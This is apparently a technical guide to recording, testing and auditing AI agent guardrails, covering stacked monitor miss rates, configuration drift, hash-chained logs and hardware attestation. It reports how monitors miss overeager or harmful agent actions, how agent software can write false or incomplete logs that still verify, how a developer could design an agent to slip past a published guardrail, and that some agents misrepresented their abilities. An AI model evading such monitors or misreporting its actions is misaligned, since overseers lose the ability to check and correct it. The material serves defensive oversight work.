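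Results per action can differ greatly from results per run. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe run as a false positive if the guardrail intervenes at any step. If auto mode's 0.4% false positive rate applied independently to each call, auto mode would interrupt about 18% of harmless 50-call runs. *DreamGuard* also counts an unsafe run as caught if the guardrail intervenes at any point before the run ends, so an intervention could count even if the agent had already sent a confidential email. The manifest should state whether the counts refer to actions or runs, and whether the guardrail acted in time.

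### Stacked guardrails

A company that attaches two guardrails, each of which misses 10% of attacks, might expect only 1% to get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which independent safeguards reduce the probability of failure from 1% to one in ten billion. But the general formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

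and the last term equals B's ordinary miss rate only if the two guardrails' errors are independent.

Yang ran Claude Haiku and Claude Opus as separate checks on the 560 harmful actions, and each missed 59, or 10.5%. They missed 29 of the same actions, about half of each model's misses. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only about six. Errors from DeepSeek, a model from another company, overlapped with the other models' about as much, so buying checks from different vendors may not help.

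Combining a model with the 174-rule layer worked better. The rule layer and Opus missed seven of the same actions, close to the eight expected if their errors were independent. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of guardrail, though Yang does not claim that their errors are independent. The rule layer missed 53% of harmful actions in one set, mostly about cloud systems, which its rules weren't written to cover. On risky shell commands collected by another team, its errors overlapped more with the models'. Yang also did not test attackers who adapt to the guardrails.

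Improving one guardrail doesn't necessarily improve the stack. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three models had missed. An extra check can increase misses if it can overrule a block. Auto mode's first stage alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of real calls. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of real calls but missed 17% of overeager actions.

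The company should therefore test the guardrails together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that attacks on a model protected by six layers succeeded on 6.3% of harmful requests, compared with the 1.3% predicted from separate tests of each layer. With a seventh layer, none of 300 attempts succeeded. The paper reports this as "no successful attack found" within the search budget, and a manifest should use similar wording instead of recording a breach rate of zero.

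The test record also has to state whether escalations count as caught or missed. GPT-5.5, another of Yang's checking models, sent 47 harmful actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. For InvestorRelationsAgent, an escalated notice counts as stopped even if nobody replies, because its manifest sets the outcome on timeout to "reject".

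A stack's results may not carry over to another agent. *NRT-Bench* (2026) simulates attacks on agents operating a control room. In its tests, one stack of guardrails reduced the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, but increased it by 9.8 points when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same defensive settings. This may be because the agents running on Haiku wrote more of their harmful messages as ordinary prose, which the guardrails didn't recognise as actions to check. The firm should therefore link each stack result to the model that the agent used and the path through the agents, and repeat the test when either changes.

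## Tracking changes and detecting drift

Test results and approvals apply only to the configuration that somebody tested or approved, so the private equity firm needs to notice when that configuration changes. Drift can start when somebody edits the manifest without a proper review. The running agent may then match the file exactly while both are wrong, but the firm can catch the edit by comparing the manifest with the last approved version. Drift can also start when the running agent changes while the manifest stays the same, which the firm can catch only by examining the agent itself.

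### Edits to the manifest

Software teams have tracked changes to files for decades, but agents have more kinds of parts. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) compares existing practices and finds that none has a single model for an agent's components, their versions and their dependencies. A company can still detect many changes with digests, version numbers and a field-by-field comparison.

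The firm can store a manifest's digest when somebody approves the file, then compute it again before release. If the two differ, the file has changed. The digest doesn't show what changed, and an extra space is enough to alter it even when every setting is the same. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, ran into this problem while tracking entries in the public registry of MCP servers. One program removed surrounding spaces before computing digests and another did not, which produced 34 false alarms out of 781. The usual remedy is to put the file into a standard form, with fixed field order and spacing, before computing the digest.

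In semantic versioning, which AML's numbering resembles, developers mark a breaking change by raising the first part of the version number and a small fix by raising the last. The person who makes the change also chooses the number, so it is only as reliable as that person's judgement. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, cites research on Maven, a repository of Java packages, which found that releases broke compatibility regardless of their version numbers. A compatible change to a guardrail can also be dangerous. Changing an approval's timeout outcome from "reject" to "proceed" breaks no other software, so a developer could honestly number it as a small fix.

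Comparing an agent's definition with the approved one field by field avoids relying on the developer's label. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that does this in two steps. It first computes a digest of selected fields, such as the agent's prompt, model, tools and mode of human oversight, and stops if the digest matches the approved one. Otherwise, it retrieves the approved definition and lists the fields that differ. The digest excludes counters and timestamps because they would change it every day.

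A comparison can find changes only in the fields the manifest records. Quadri counts 18 fields, though the published list has 19, and none is explicitly for guardrails or their thresholds. Unless a company stores those settings in one of the listed fields, somebody could loosen a jailbreak filter without changing the digest.

#### An unreviewed edit

Suppose a developer shortens InvestorRelationsAgent's instructions and saves the manifest as version 8. A colleague reads the new instructions and approves the file. Before the release, the developer hears complaints about capital call notices that expired overnight and changes one more line, keeping the same version number. The firm's deployment gate then compares the file with the approved copy:

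```
manifest version:   8 -> 8
manifest digest:    sha256:71be... -> sha256:e9a4...
approvals / send_notice / on_timeout:   reject -> proceed
```

The version number did not change. The changed digest is enough to stop the release, but a reviewer who saw only the digest might assume that someone had fixed a typo. The third line shows that an unanswered request would now count as approval.

The firm can set a review rule for each field, so that a new `on_timeout` value goes to the security team while a reworded `purpose` needs only a colleague's approval. For thresholds, the rule should depend on whether the change tightens or loosens the guardrail, which a program can determine only if the manifest records whether lower is stricter. Quadri's toolkit lets a customer raise a weight in its risk scores above the platform's default but produces an error if the customer tries to set it lower. A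 company could similarly let teams tighten guardrails freely and require approval to loosen them, though a filter that is too tight can block legitimate work.

### What AgentRiskBOM's experiment tested

The most direct test of automatic change detection comes from Dutta and Moharir, who published AgentRiskBOM in June 2026. Their format has ten groups of fields:

- the agent's identity, including its owner, purpose and environment
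- the model
- prompts and policies
- tools, with their permissions and side effects
- memory and data
- orchestration, such as step limits and sandboxing
- autonomy and authority, including approval gates and an emergency stop
- communication with other agents
- audit logs
- provenance, meaning who or what generated the record, and when

Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents, including the coding assistant Aider, the document assistant PrivateGPT and the multi-agent system MetaGPT. They also wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as memory leakage and missing approval, and asked whether each format had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. In a second comparison, they scored the formats on 16 dimensions, with half a point for partial coverage.

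| Format | Dimensions covered, out of 16 | Applicable risk categories visible |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | 1 | 10.5% |
| AI bill of materials | 1.5 | 20.9% |
| Machine-learning bill of materials | 2 | Not reported |
| AgentRiskBOM | 14 | 100% |

Dutta and Moharir chose the 16 dimensions themselves, and every older format scores zero on 13 of them. Two of those 13, a comparison of changes by risk and a score for readiness to investigate incidents, are features of their own tool. On the other three dimensions (software dependencies, model metadata and the origin of datasets), AgentRiskBOM scores one point and the machine-learning bill of materials scores two. The table is good evidence that older inventories omit an agent's permissions, but a different list of dimensions would have produced a different gap in scores.

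To test change detection, Dutta and Moharir changed up to three randomly chosen fields in each agent's record. The changes included adding a tool, increasing autonomy, turning off logging, removing an approval gate and switching the model provider. The comparison program found all 33 changes and classified each one correctly.

A perfect score is less impressive here than it would be for a jailbreak filter, because the experiment put each change directly into a declared field and the program then compared those fields. A miss would have been a programming error. The result shows that a company can automate this part of a review, but the experiment didn't test changes that never reach the file, such as an administrator removing a guardrail in a web portal. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format "depends on accurate declarations". Their list of change types also omits changes to a guardrail's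 threshold. The experiment measured only recall, so it doesn't show how many harmless edits would raise an alarm.

The tool also gives each agent a risk score out of 100, based on factors such as its autonomy, its most dangerous tool and the sensitivity of its data. The mean was 53.5, and AutoGPT had the highest score, 71. When Dutta and Moharir scored the agents again with a different formula, the rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean an identical order). But the two formulas gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", to only six of the 13 agents (46%). A company could reasonably review an agent when its score rises. Blocking every agent labelled "High" would be harder to justify, since another plausible formula might label many of them differently.

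The agents scored low on auditability, averaging 34.6 out of 100 for coding agents and 21.0 for retrieval agents, which answer questions by looking up documents. The scores combine factors including logging, tamper protection for logs, control over prompt changes and digests of tool descriptions. Without such records, a company that discovers drift may be unable to tell when it began or which actions it affected. The scores describe a small set of open-source projects, and a company that deploys one can add its own logging.

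### A new registration for every change

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (March 2026) proposes registering each version of an agent separately. When a company registers an agent, a central policy engine stores a digest of the agent's definition. Any later change, such as a revised prompt or a new tool, creates a new registration and retires the old one. At the start of each task, the engine computes a digest of the running definition and compares it with the registered one. If they differ, the agent can't start.

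This check detects edits that skipped registration and changes made directly on a server. It could also catch an agent that had rewritten its own prompt, as some agents that run code can. But the check runs at the start of a task, so an agent that changed itself an hour into a long task could continue until the task ended.

The proposal has a more serious gap for guardrails. It keeps the company's policies separate from the agent's definition, so a policy change reaches every agent immediately without creating a new registration for any of them. The engine does log the policy version in force at each step of a task. The private equity firm could also include the policy package's digest in each agent's definition, but then changing a single threshold would require a new registration for every agent. That is manageable if a person reviews the shared change once and software handles the registrations.

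The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it has no figures on how often the check would stop an agent because of a harmless edit. Two of its three authors list an affiliation with Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind.

### Comparing the manifest with the running system

A program checks the manifest against the running system by collecting the live settings and comparing them with the file. *RIVA* (2026) uses AI agents for a similar check in cloud infrastructure, querying deployed resources to see whether they still match a written specification. Interpreting most guardrail settings doesn't require a language model, since an ordinary program can tell "block" from "allow".

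#### A setting left over from an outage

Suppose that the model behind InvestorRelationsAgent's confidentiality check becomes unavailable at three on a Thursday afternoon. The check fails closed, so the agent stops answering. An engineer switches the check's error setting to "allow" to restore the service, and forgets to switch it back. At two the next morning, a program compares the manifest with the settings that the agent's software reports:

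| Setting | Manifest, version 7 | Running system |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt digest | `sha256:3fa9...` | `sha256:3fa9...` |
| Policy package | 0.2.0, `sha256:c41d...` | 0.2.0, `sha256:c41d...` |
| Confidentiality check, threshold | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Confidentiality check, on error | block | **allow** |
| `send_notice`, daily limit | 20 | 20 |

Comparing versions of the manifest would have found nothing, because nobody edited it. The prompt and policy digests also match, because the error setting is part of the application, not the policy package.

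The program can't determine whether the manifest or the live setting is correct. Usually the firm should restore the setting recorded in the manifest, but someone may have changed it for a good reason and not recorded the change. Restoring "block" automatically while the outage continued would also stop the agent again. The program could instead alert the agent's owner and set a short deadline for restoring the setting or requesting an exception.

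The agent in this example ran with the wrong setting for eleven hours before the comparison. If the engineer had changed it back at midnight, the comparison would have found no difference, even though some answers might have gone out unchecked that afternoon. The firm therefore also needs a log of configuration changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) combines scans after each commit to an agent's configuration with scans on a fixed schedule. Scanning only after commits would have missed the engineer's change, which never went through the repository.

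#### Settings and behaviour

Matching settings don't guarantee matching behaviour. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) compared ways to detect drift in agents' skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks. Comparing the old and new text caught 30% of the drift, while running test cases in a full working environment caught all of it. Neither method raised false alarms. Running test cases takes more work because the company has to maintain the environment. For InvestorRelationsAgent, the firm could compare settings every night and repeat the deployment gate's trial run, with its dummy phone number, once a week.

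Human oversight can drift as well. Quadri's toolkit records both the oversight mode a company configured for an agent and the mode used in each run. An agent set to "hybrid", for example, might run without human involvement 90% of the time. Its setting would still match the manifest, so only a count of actual runs would reveal the difference. The private equity firm could use a simpler check, comparing the number of notices sent each week with the number a manager approved.

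### Changes that leave the manifest untouched

Some changes require no edit to either the manifest or the agent's own settings, so both comparisons can come back clean.

| What changes | Why the manifest stays the same | How to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's model | The provider keeps the model's name | Log the model that answered; repeat the tests |
| A remote tool server | Another company runs it at the same address | Compare its tool descriptions and test responses |
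| A shared guardrail | The manifest refers to it by name | Record its digest and check it regularly |
| An exception that expires | The date passes without anyone editing the file | Check dates every day |

#### Models

A dated model name is better than a general one, but it doesn't guarantee constant behaviour. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to decide how much to invest in a startup, using identical pitches from founders who differed in name and university. Facchini tested one of the models, OpenAI's `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, in September 2025 and again a year later with the same prompts. The overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). For example, the advantage for founders from elite universities fell by about a fifth, although no single change remained significant in the strictest analysis. Facchini repeated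 the test five weeks later and detected no further change.

The cause is unknown, partly because the 2025 responses did not record which model had answered. Facchini studied investment decisions, not guardrails. But a guardrail that relies on a provider's model could change in the same way, and a modest shift in its scores could move borderline messages across a threshold.

Providers' own documents describe several ways this can happen. OpenAI states that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can affect a model's output. Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on July 1, 2026, with a new safety filter but the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). On October 8, Google began sending requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. According to Facchini, Google disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

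Companies can't rely on much notice. Providers promise between zero and six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less than its own policy promised. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` on January 14, 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. *Recursive Governance* suggests polling the provider's interface for new model versions, which could reveal a replacement but probably not a new safety filter on the same model. Facchini recommends recording which model answered each request and repeating an audit after a redirect or shutdown notice. The firm should also repeat its guardrail tests at those points, and run them on a schedule to catch unannounced changes.

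#### Remote tools

Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the latest versions of MCP servers had modified or dropped 54.6% of their original tools. The share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Kraishan examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Among the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes may just be reworded descriptions, but 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name, so an agent that used one of them might have begun sending data to a different operator.

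The registry doesn't store the servers' tool definitions, so a company has to record those itself. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes MCPShield, a program that keeps digests of tool-server configurations in a lockfile, a file that fixes the exact versions in use. This detects edits to a configuration, but not a change in a server's behaviour when its configuration stays the same.

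*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool's behaviour directly. When a company approves a tool, the program sends it a set of test inputs and stores the responses. Later, it sends a random selection of the same inputs and compares the new responses with the stored ones, ignoring details such as timestamps. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools changed their responses though their version numbers stayed the same.

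In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues swapped an agent's tools for altered copies, which corrupted 15 of its 16 tasks. Checking the tools' responses to test inputs reduced this to nine. The agent's task success rate was the same with and without the check, so a company that watched only that rate would have missed the problem. The check always passed two of the altered tools because none of the test inputs triggered their new behaviour. It also can't detect a tool that returns the right answer while secretly copying data elsewhere. For a tool such as `send_notice`, the firm would need a test version, since every test input would otherwise send an email.

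Bharti found that rechecking only the tool servers that change most is a poor way to catch changes to the registry's descriptions. Three-quarters of the servers observed for long enough never changed their entries in 89 days, while the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. But rechecking the 5% with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because most of these servers had never changed a description before. Bharti recommends comparing digests to catch changes as they happen, with a periodic check of the whole catalogue. Registry descriptions are only short summaries, so a company would also have to fetch the tool definitions from each server it uses.

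#### Shared guardrails and expired exceptions

One edit to a shared guardrail can affect many agents. If each manifest records the guardrail's digest, a nightly comparison will find the change, but it could produce fifty alerts for one edit. An index of which agents use each guardrail would let the firm review the edit once, before it takes effect, and then test the agents it is most likely to disrupt. Quadri's toolkit does something comparable for agents copied from other agents. When the original's risk score rises, the toolkit adds eight points to the score of each direct copy and four to the score of each copy of a copy.

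Expired exceptions are easy to miss because nothing technical changes. InvestorRelationsAgent's exception for `send_notice` expires on January 31, 2027. On February 1, the manifest will have the same digest as the day before, and the running system will still match it, but the agent will be breaking a company rule. The deployment gate would catch this at the next release, which might be months away. The nightly program should check every expiry date and warn the owner a few weeks in advance, so the firm has time to write and test the replacement check.

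## Proving that the recorded guardrails ran

Suppose one of the private equity firm's investors asks in January for evidence that the confidentiality check ran on every answer InvestorRelationsAgent gave in December. The nightly comparisons show that the agent's settings matched the manifest at 2 a.m. each day, but not that the check ran on any particular answer. The firm could offer several kinds of evidence, each of which requires the investor to trust a different party.

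| Evidence | What it rules out | Whom the investor must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned manifest | Nothing | Everyone who can edit the file |
| Signed manifest | Edits by anyone without the signing key | The signer, and whoever runs the agent |
| Log entry with the manifest's digest | Doubt about which version applied to an answer | The program that writes the log, and everyone who can edit it |
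| Tamper-evident log, with a copy of its latest digest held elsewhere | Unnoticed changes to entries up to that digest | The program that writes the log |
| Second record from an independent system | Unlogged actions that passed through that system | Whoever runs the second system |
| Hardware-backed attestation | A response from different guardrail code | The hardware's operator, the published code and any outside services it calls |

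### Signed files and log entries

To sign a manifest, the head of security uses a private key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signer can still rewrite the manifest in January, date it December and sign it again. The firm can prevent this backdating by having an outside service timestamp each signature, or by sending the investor the manifest's digest on the day it takes effect.

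A signed manifest doesn't prove that the guardrails it lists ran. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's configuration includes an approval step, but Zhao classes the claim as "undecidable" from the configuration alone, which contains no record of any email.

The private equity firm therefore needs an entry for each time the check runs, such as this one:

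```yaml
time: 2026-12-10T11:42:07Z
run: 88213
manifest_digest: sha256:2b90...
guardrail: investor-confidentiality
check_model_served: gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14
answer_digest: sha256:a07f...
score: 0.12
outcome: passed
```

The entry links one answer to one version of the manifest. The software should also log a digest of the configuration it has loaded, because a manifest digest copied from a file doesn't show which configuration is in use. The `outcome` line records what happened when the check ran, which the digests don't show. When the engineer in the earlier example left the check's error setting on "allow", every digest still matched, but an outcome of "check failed, answer released" would have revealed the problem.

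Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, prove that if the relevant log entries all lack a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. The software should save each entry before it releases the answer, because if it released the answer first, a crash could leave that answer with no entry. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a system built around this problem. The system stores the policy's identity with each decision and makes explicit whether the record has been durably saved.

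### Tamper-evident logs

An administrator can edit an ordinary log without leaving a trace. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a digest that depends on the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation service for agents, computes it as

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's digest, and SHA-256 is a standard method of computing digests. If somebody changes entry 40, its digest no longer matches the one that entry 41 was built on. Deleting an entry leaves a gap in the numbering.

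An administrator who controls the whole log can get around this by changing entry 40 and recomputing every later digest. The service therefore lets operators copy the latest digest to storage that the administrator can't alter. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for the same purpose. The private equity firm could instead email the digest to its outside auditor every night. An administrator could still rewrite entries added since the last email, but changing an earlier entry would produce a digest that doesn't match the auditor's copy.

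The log may contain investors' personal data, which the firm can't keep forever. The chain in *aiAuthZ* covers only digests of the stored messages, so an operator can erase old messages without breaking the chain.

This kind of log adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Checking and recording added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

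#### False entries and missing entries

A hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to the coding agent Aider and making Aider's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

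Records can also be incomplete by accident. When a model sent several tool calls at once to the coding agent SWE-agent, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, this or a similar rejection left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

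Reading the log more carefully doesn't help much. The model that was best at telling altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

Zhao explains why analysis can't fix this. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and an unapproved one, which it omits from its log. Its log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only the two approved emails. Any method that uses the log alone must reach the same verdict in both cases, so it can't safely conclude that every email had approval. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature is valid in both cases.

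### A second record

The remedy is a record that the agent's own software doesn't write. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between each agent's software and its model, and of the processes the agent ran. They then compared it with the agent's record, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the agent's record as a fabrication. On the runs with GPT-5.5, for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

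The private equity firm already has systems that could provide a second record. Its email gateway can log every notice that leaves the company, and the firm can match those notices with the managers' approvals. The confidentiality check runs on an OpenAI model, so if OpenAI stores the firm's calls, each answer in December should have a matching call to GPT-4.1 mini. Dai and colleagues found that the provider's stored copy of every call matched their ledger exactly. A matching call would show that the check ran, but not that the firm's software acted on the result. To show that, the firm would need to compare the answers the check rejected with those its web server sent to users.

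Approvals need the same care. In Zhao's example, an agent's chat window records that a user confirmed an email to the press, but the separate server that issues approvals has no matching entry. The chat confirmation doesn't count, because Zhao's invented firm requires the server to hold an approval that names the recipient and the attachment. If that server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim that a person approves every external email. For `send_notice`, the firm should likewise have a separate system store each approval with the recipient and a digest of the notice.

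Supporting a claim requires a record of every relevant action, while a single reliable counterexample can disprove it, so the firm should make a narrow claim. "InvestorRelationsAgent is protected by a confidentiality check" is too vague to test. Zhao recommends specifying the policy version, the period, the records, who writes them and the rule for reaching a verdict before anyone looks at the evidence. The firm could claim that every answer sent to a user between December 3 and December 31 had passed the check in version 7 of the manifest, and name the check's log, OpenAI's stored calls and the web server's log as the evidence.

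### Proof-of-Guardrail

All these records depend on somebody at the firm or one of its suppliers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which a user knows nothing about the developer of an online agent and suspects that the advertised guardrail may not be running. The developer doesn't want to reveal the agent's prompts.

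Their solution uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The hardware can also issue an attestation, which is a signed statement of exactly which program is running there. The process has five steps:

1. The developer loads a wrapper program containing the guardrail and its settings into the protected area. The hardware computes a digest of the wrapper, called a measurement.
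2. The developer then loads the private agent. The measurement doesn't cover it, so its prompts stay secret.
3. When a user sends a message, the wrapper passes it to the agent and applies the guardrail to the agent's inputs and outputs, and to its tool calls where relevant.
4. The wrapper computes a digest of the message and the response, and the hardware signs a statement containing this digest and the measurement.
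5. The user computes the expected measurement from the wrapper's published code and compares it with the one in the statement. The user also checks the digest and the signature.

If a developer changed the threshold, the guardrail's measurement wouldn't match the one the user computed from the published code. A manifest could include the expected measurement, so a user could tell whether a response came from the recorded guardrail.

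Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. Inside the protected area, the agent can reach a language model only through a local server that applies the guardrail. They simulated three kinds of tampering. Changing a line of the guardrail's code altered the measurement in all 10 attempts, and changing a byte of the attestation invalidated its signature in all 100. Changing the response after the hardware had signed the statement produced a mismatched digest in all 100 attempts.

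#### Speed and cost

The protected area made the guardrails and the agent's responses between 25% and 38% slower. For example, the content filter took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Generating an attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took about five. Few people chatting with an agent would mind the delay.

The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one that could run OpenClaw. That is roughly $140 a month instead of $7.50. A company that already runs its agents on larger machines would see a smaller increase. The engineering work would probably cost far more than the machine.

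#### What the proof leaves open

Jin and colleagues warn that developers should not present proof of execution as proof of safety. The filter they used, Llama Guard 3, had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54 on unsafe content, so it missed 46% of unsafe messages. A response that it wrongly let through would still come with a valid attestation. A dishonest developer could also study the published guardrail and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it. The tampering tests didn't cover this attack or an agent that breaks out of the wrapper. To reduce the risk of a breakout, Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, not code that the protected area could run.

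Users also have to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on OpenRouter, an outside service, rather than in the protected area. The attestation can show that the wrapper was programmed to send messages there, but not which model answered. If a provider silently served a different model, as happened in Yang's tests, the attestation would stay the same.

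Another gap in the demonstration on the messaging service Telegram is that its attestation covers the agent's response but not the user's question. A dishonest operator could therefore present an attested "yes" from one conversation as the answer to a different question. The general design can include the question, and anyone relying on such proofs should insist that it does.

An attestation would prove which configuration the private equity firm ran, but not that the configuration was adequate. In the original version of the system, no guardrail checked InvestorRelationsAgent's answers after a handoff. If the firm had run that version in a protected area, the leaked phone number could have come with a valid attestation. The firm would also have to show its guardrails to whoever checks the measurement, although it has good reason to keep the topic filter's instructions secret. It could let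 an auditor inspect the code privately and publish only the expected measurement, but investors would then have to trust the auditor.

### Evidence tied to a version

An investor who knows that a guardrail ran will also want test results for the version that ran. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype agent-sharing registry that links test results to versions. The registry stores each manifest under its own digest, so anyone who downloads a manifest can check it against that digest.

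Test results go into separate evidence records. Each record contains the agent's version, the manifest's digest, the test method, the inputs and settings, and digests of the outputs. It can also include an attestation. If a developer changes the manifest, its digest changes too, so readers can see that the old records belong to an earlier version. Other people can repeat the test using the recorded method and inputs.

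The registry also keeps an append-only log of each version's status, such as "active" or "revoked", with a date and a reason. It is designed never to return a revoked version when software requests an agent. This could stop a company from installing an agent with a known flaw, though it wouldn't shut down copies already running.

The records in *AgentHub* mainly support claims about what an agent can do, such as reviewing code. The private equity firm could use the same structure for the jailbreak filter's test results. The firm would still need its logs, because a test from December 1 can't show that the filter ran on December 10.

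Pautsch and colleagues have tested only how well the prototype helps users find agents, with eight agents and 24 queries, but the results suggest that an agent's own account is poor evidence. The system picked the right agent first 83% of the time when it used only written descriptions, and 74% when it also interviewed the agents about their abilities. Some agents misrepresented what they could do.

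### What the large model providers sign

A provider's signature on each model response would be a useful second record. If OpenAI signed GPT-4.1 mini's verdict on an answer, the firm could show the investor that it had called the confidentiality check and what the check returned, without the investor having to trust the firm's logs.

No large provider offers this yet, according to *Beyond Training*, which examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. None of them issues a certificate linking a response to its input and the model that produced it, and *Beyond Training* estimates that such certificates are five to ten years away. None lets customers obtain a hardware attestation through its model interface, although Google and Amazon rent out the necessary hardware. Such attestations could be available in two or three years, since they depend mostly on the providers' product decisions. The providers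 that offer evaluation tools don't sign the results. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked for a signature or public link to confirm that OpenAI had returned a particular output.

*Beyond Training* found that Anthropic and Google sign some of the data surrounding tool calls, and rated this kind of signing as ready for use. A second rater was more cautious, and the providers' documentation supports that caution. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the `signature` field as an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning. Developers send it back unchanged with their next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the field is used to verify that Claude generated the reasoning. But the provider does this check when it receives the data back, so an investor can't perform it. In Anthropic's examples,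 the text that the user reads has no signature.

Google's *Thought signatures* similarly compares its signatures to a "save state" for the model's reasoning. Gemini 3 models reject a request if a tool call is missing a required signature. However, when a model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature, and developers can enter a special value to skip the check for calls the model didn't make. These choices are reasonable for keeping a conversation going, but a manifest shouldn't list either provider's signatures as proof of what an agent did.

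Even a complete signature from the provider would cover only the model's part. The firm's check for personal data is an ordinary program that runs on the firm's own computers, so no model provider could confirm that it ran.

### How much proof a company needs

Most companies that run agents for their own staff and customers can manage with signed manifests and good logs, as long as at least one relevant record comes from outside the agent's software. For InvestorRelationsAgent, the firm could send its auditor the log's latest digest every night, and compare the log with the email gateway's records and OpenAI's stored calls once a week. Low-risk agents that answer questions from public documents could do without the weekly comparison.

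The systems also need different administrators. In a small company, the same person may run the agent, the log and the email gateway, and could alter all three. Such a company is better off using records held by its email host or model provider than building another log.

Hardware-backed attestation is worth considering when people relying on a guardrail have no practical way to hold its operator to account. Someone asking an anonymous Telegram bot whether to invest their savings can't inspect its logs or send an auditor. A company choosing an agent from an unfamiliar developer may be in a similar position. The private equity firm's investors have contracts with the firm and can negotiate access to its records, so they would learn more from having an auditor compare those records than from an attestation.

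A customer might still require attestation if the operator's administrators are the main threat, for example when a supplier runs an agent on the customer's confidential data. The customer should specify which guardrail version the attestation must cover, require an attestation for every response, and treat any response without one as unchecked.

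## Using the manifest in an incident review

When an agent causes harm, an investigator has to find out which guardrails should have stopped it and why they didn't. The investigator needs the log of what the agent did, the manifest in force at the time, and the log of guardrail decisions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep similar records, including guardrail outputs, the exact version of the system and a log of changes to it. Public incident databases contain little of this because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports, so the company that deployed the agent has to collect it.

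### Joining the three records

The investigator finds the harmful answer or tool call in the action log, looks up the guardrail decisions about it, and retrieves the manifest those decisions refer to. Each lookup requires an identifier that appears in the two records it connects.

| Identifier | Where it must appear | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID | Action log and guardrail log | All the steps of one run, including handoffs |
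| Action ID, or a digest of the answer | Action log and guardrail log | One answer or tool call and the checks on it |
| Manifest digest | Guardrail log and manifest archive | A decision and the manifest in force |
| Guardrail ID | Guardrail log and manifest | A decision and that guardrail's approved settings |

Matching records by time is a poor substitute for a shared identifier, because two answers can be sent in the same second and two servers' clocks can differ. In one of Zhao's invented examples, an email has no shared identifier and the approval server has lost its log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it.

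Reviewers need the action log because a guardrail decision doesn't prove that the action followed. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) deliberately caused crashes and other faults in Oathpost, a system that approves or denies agents' tool calls. Oathpost recorded decisions for 287 requests that never received an answer. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, arrived after the agent's software would have stopped waiting for them.

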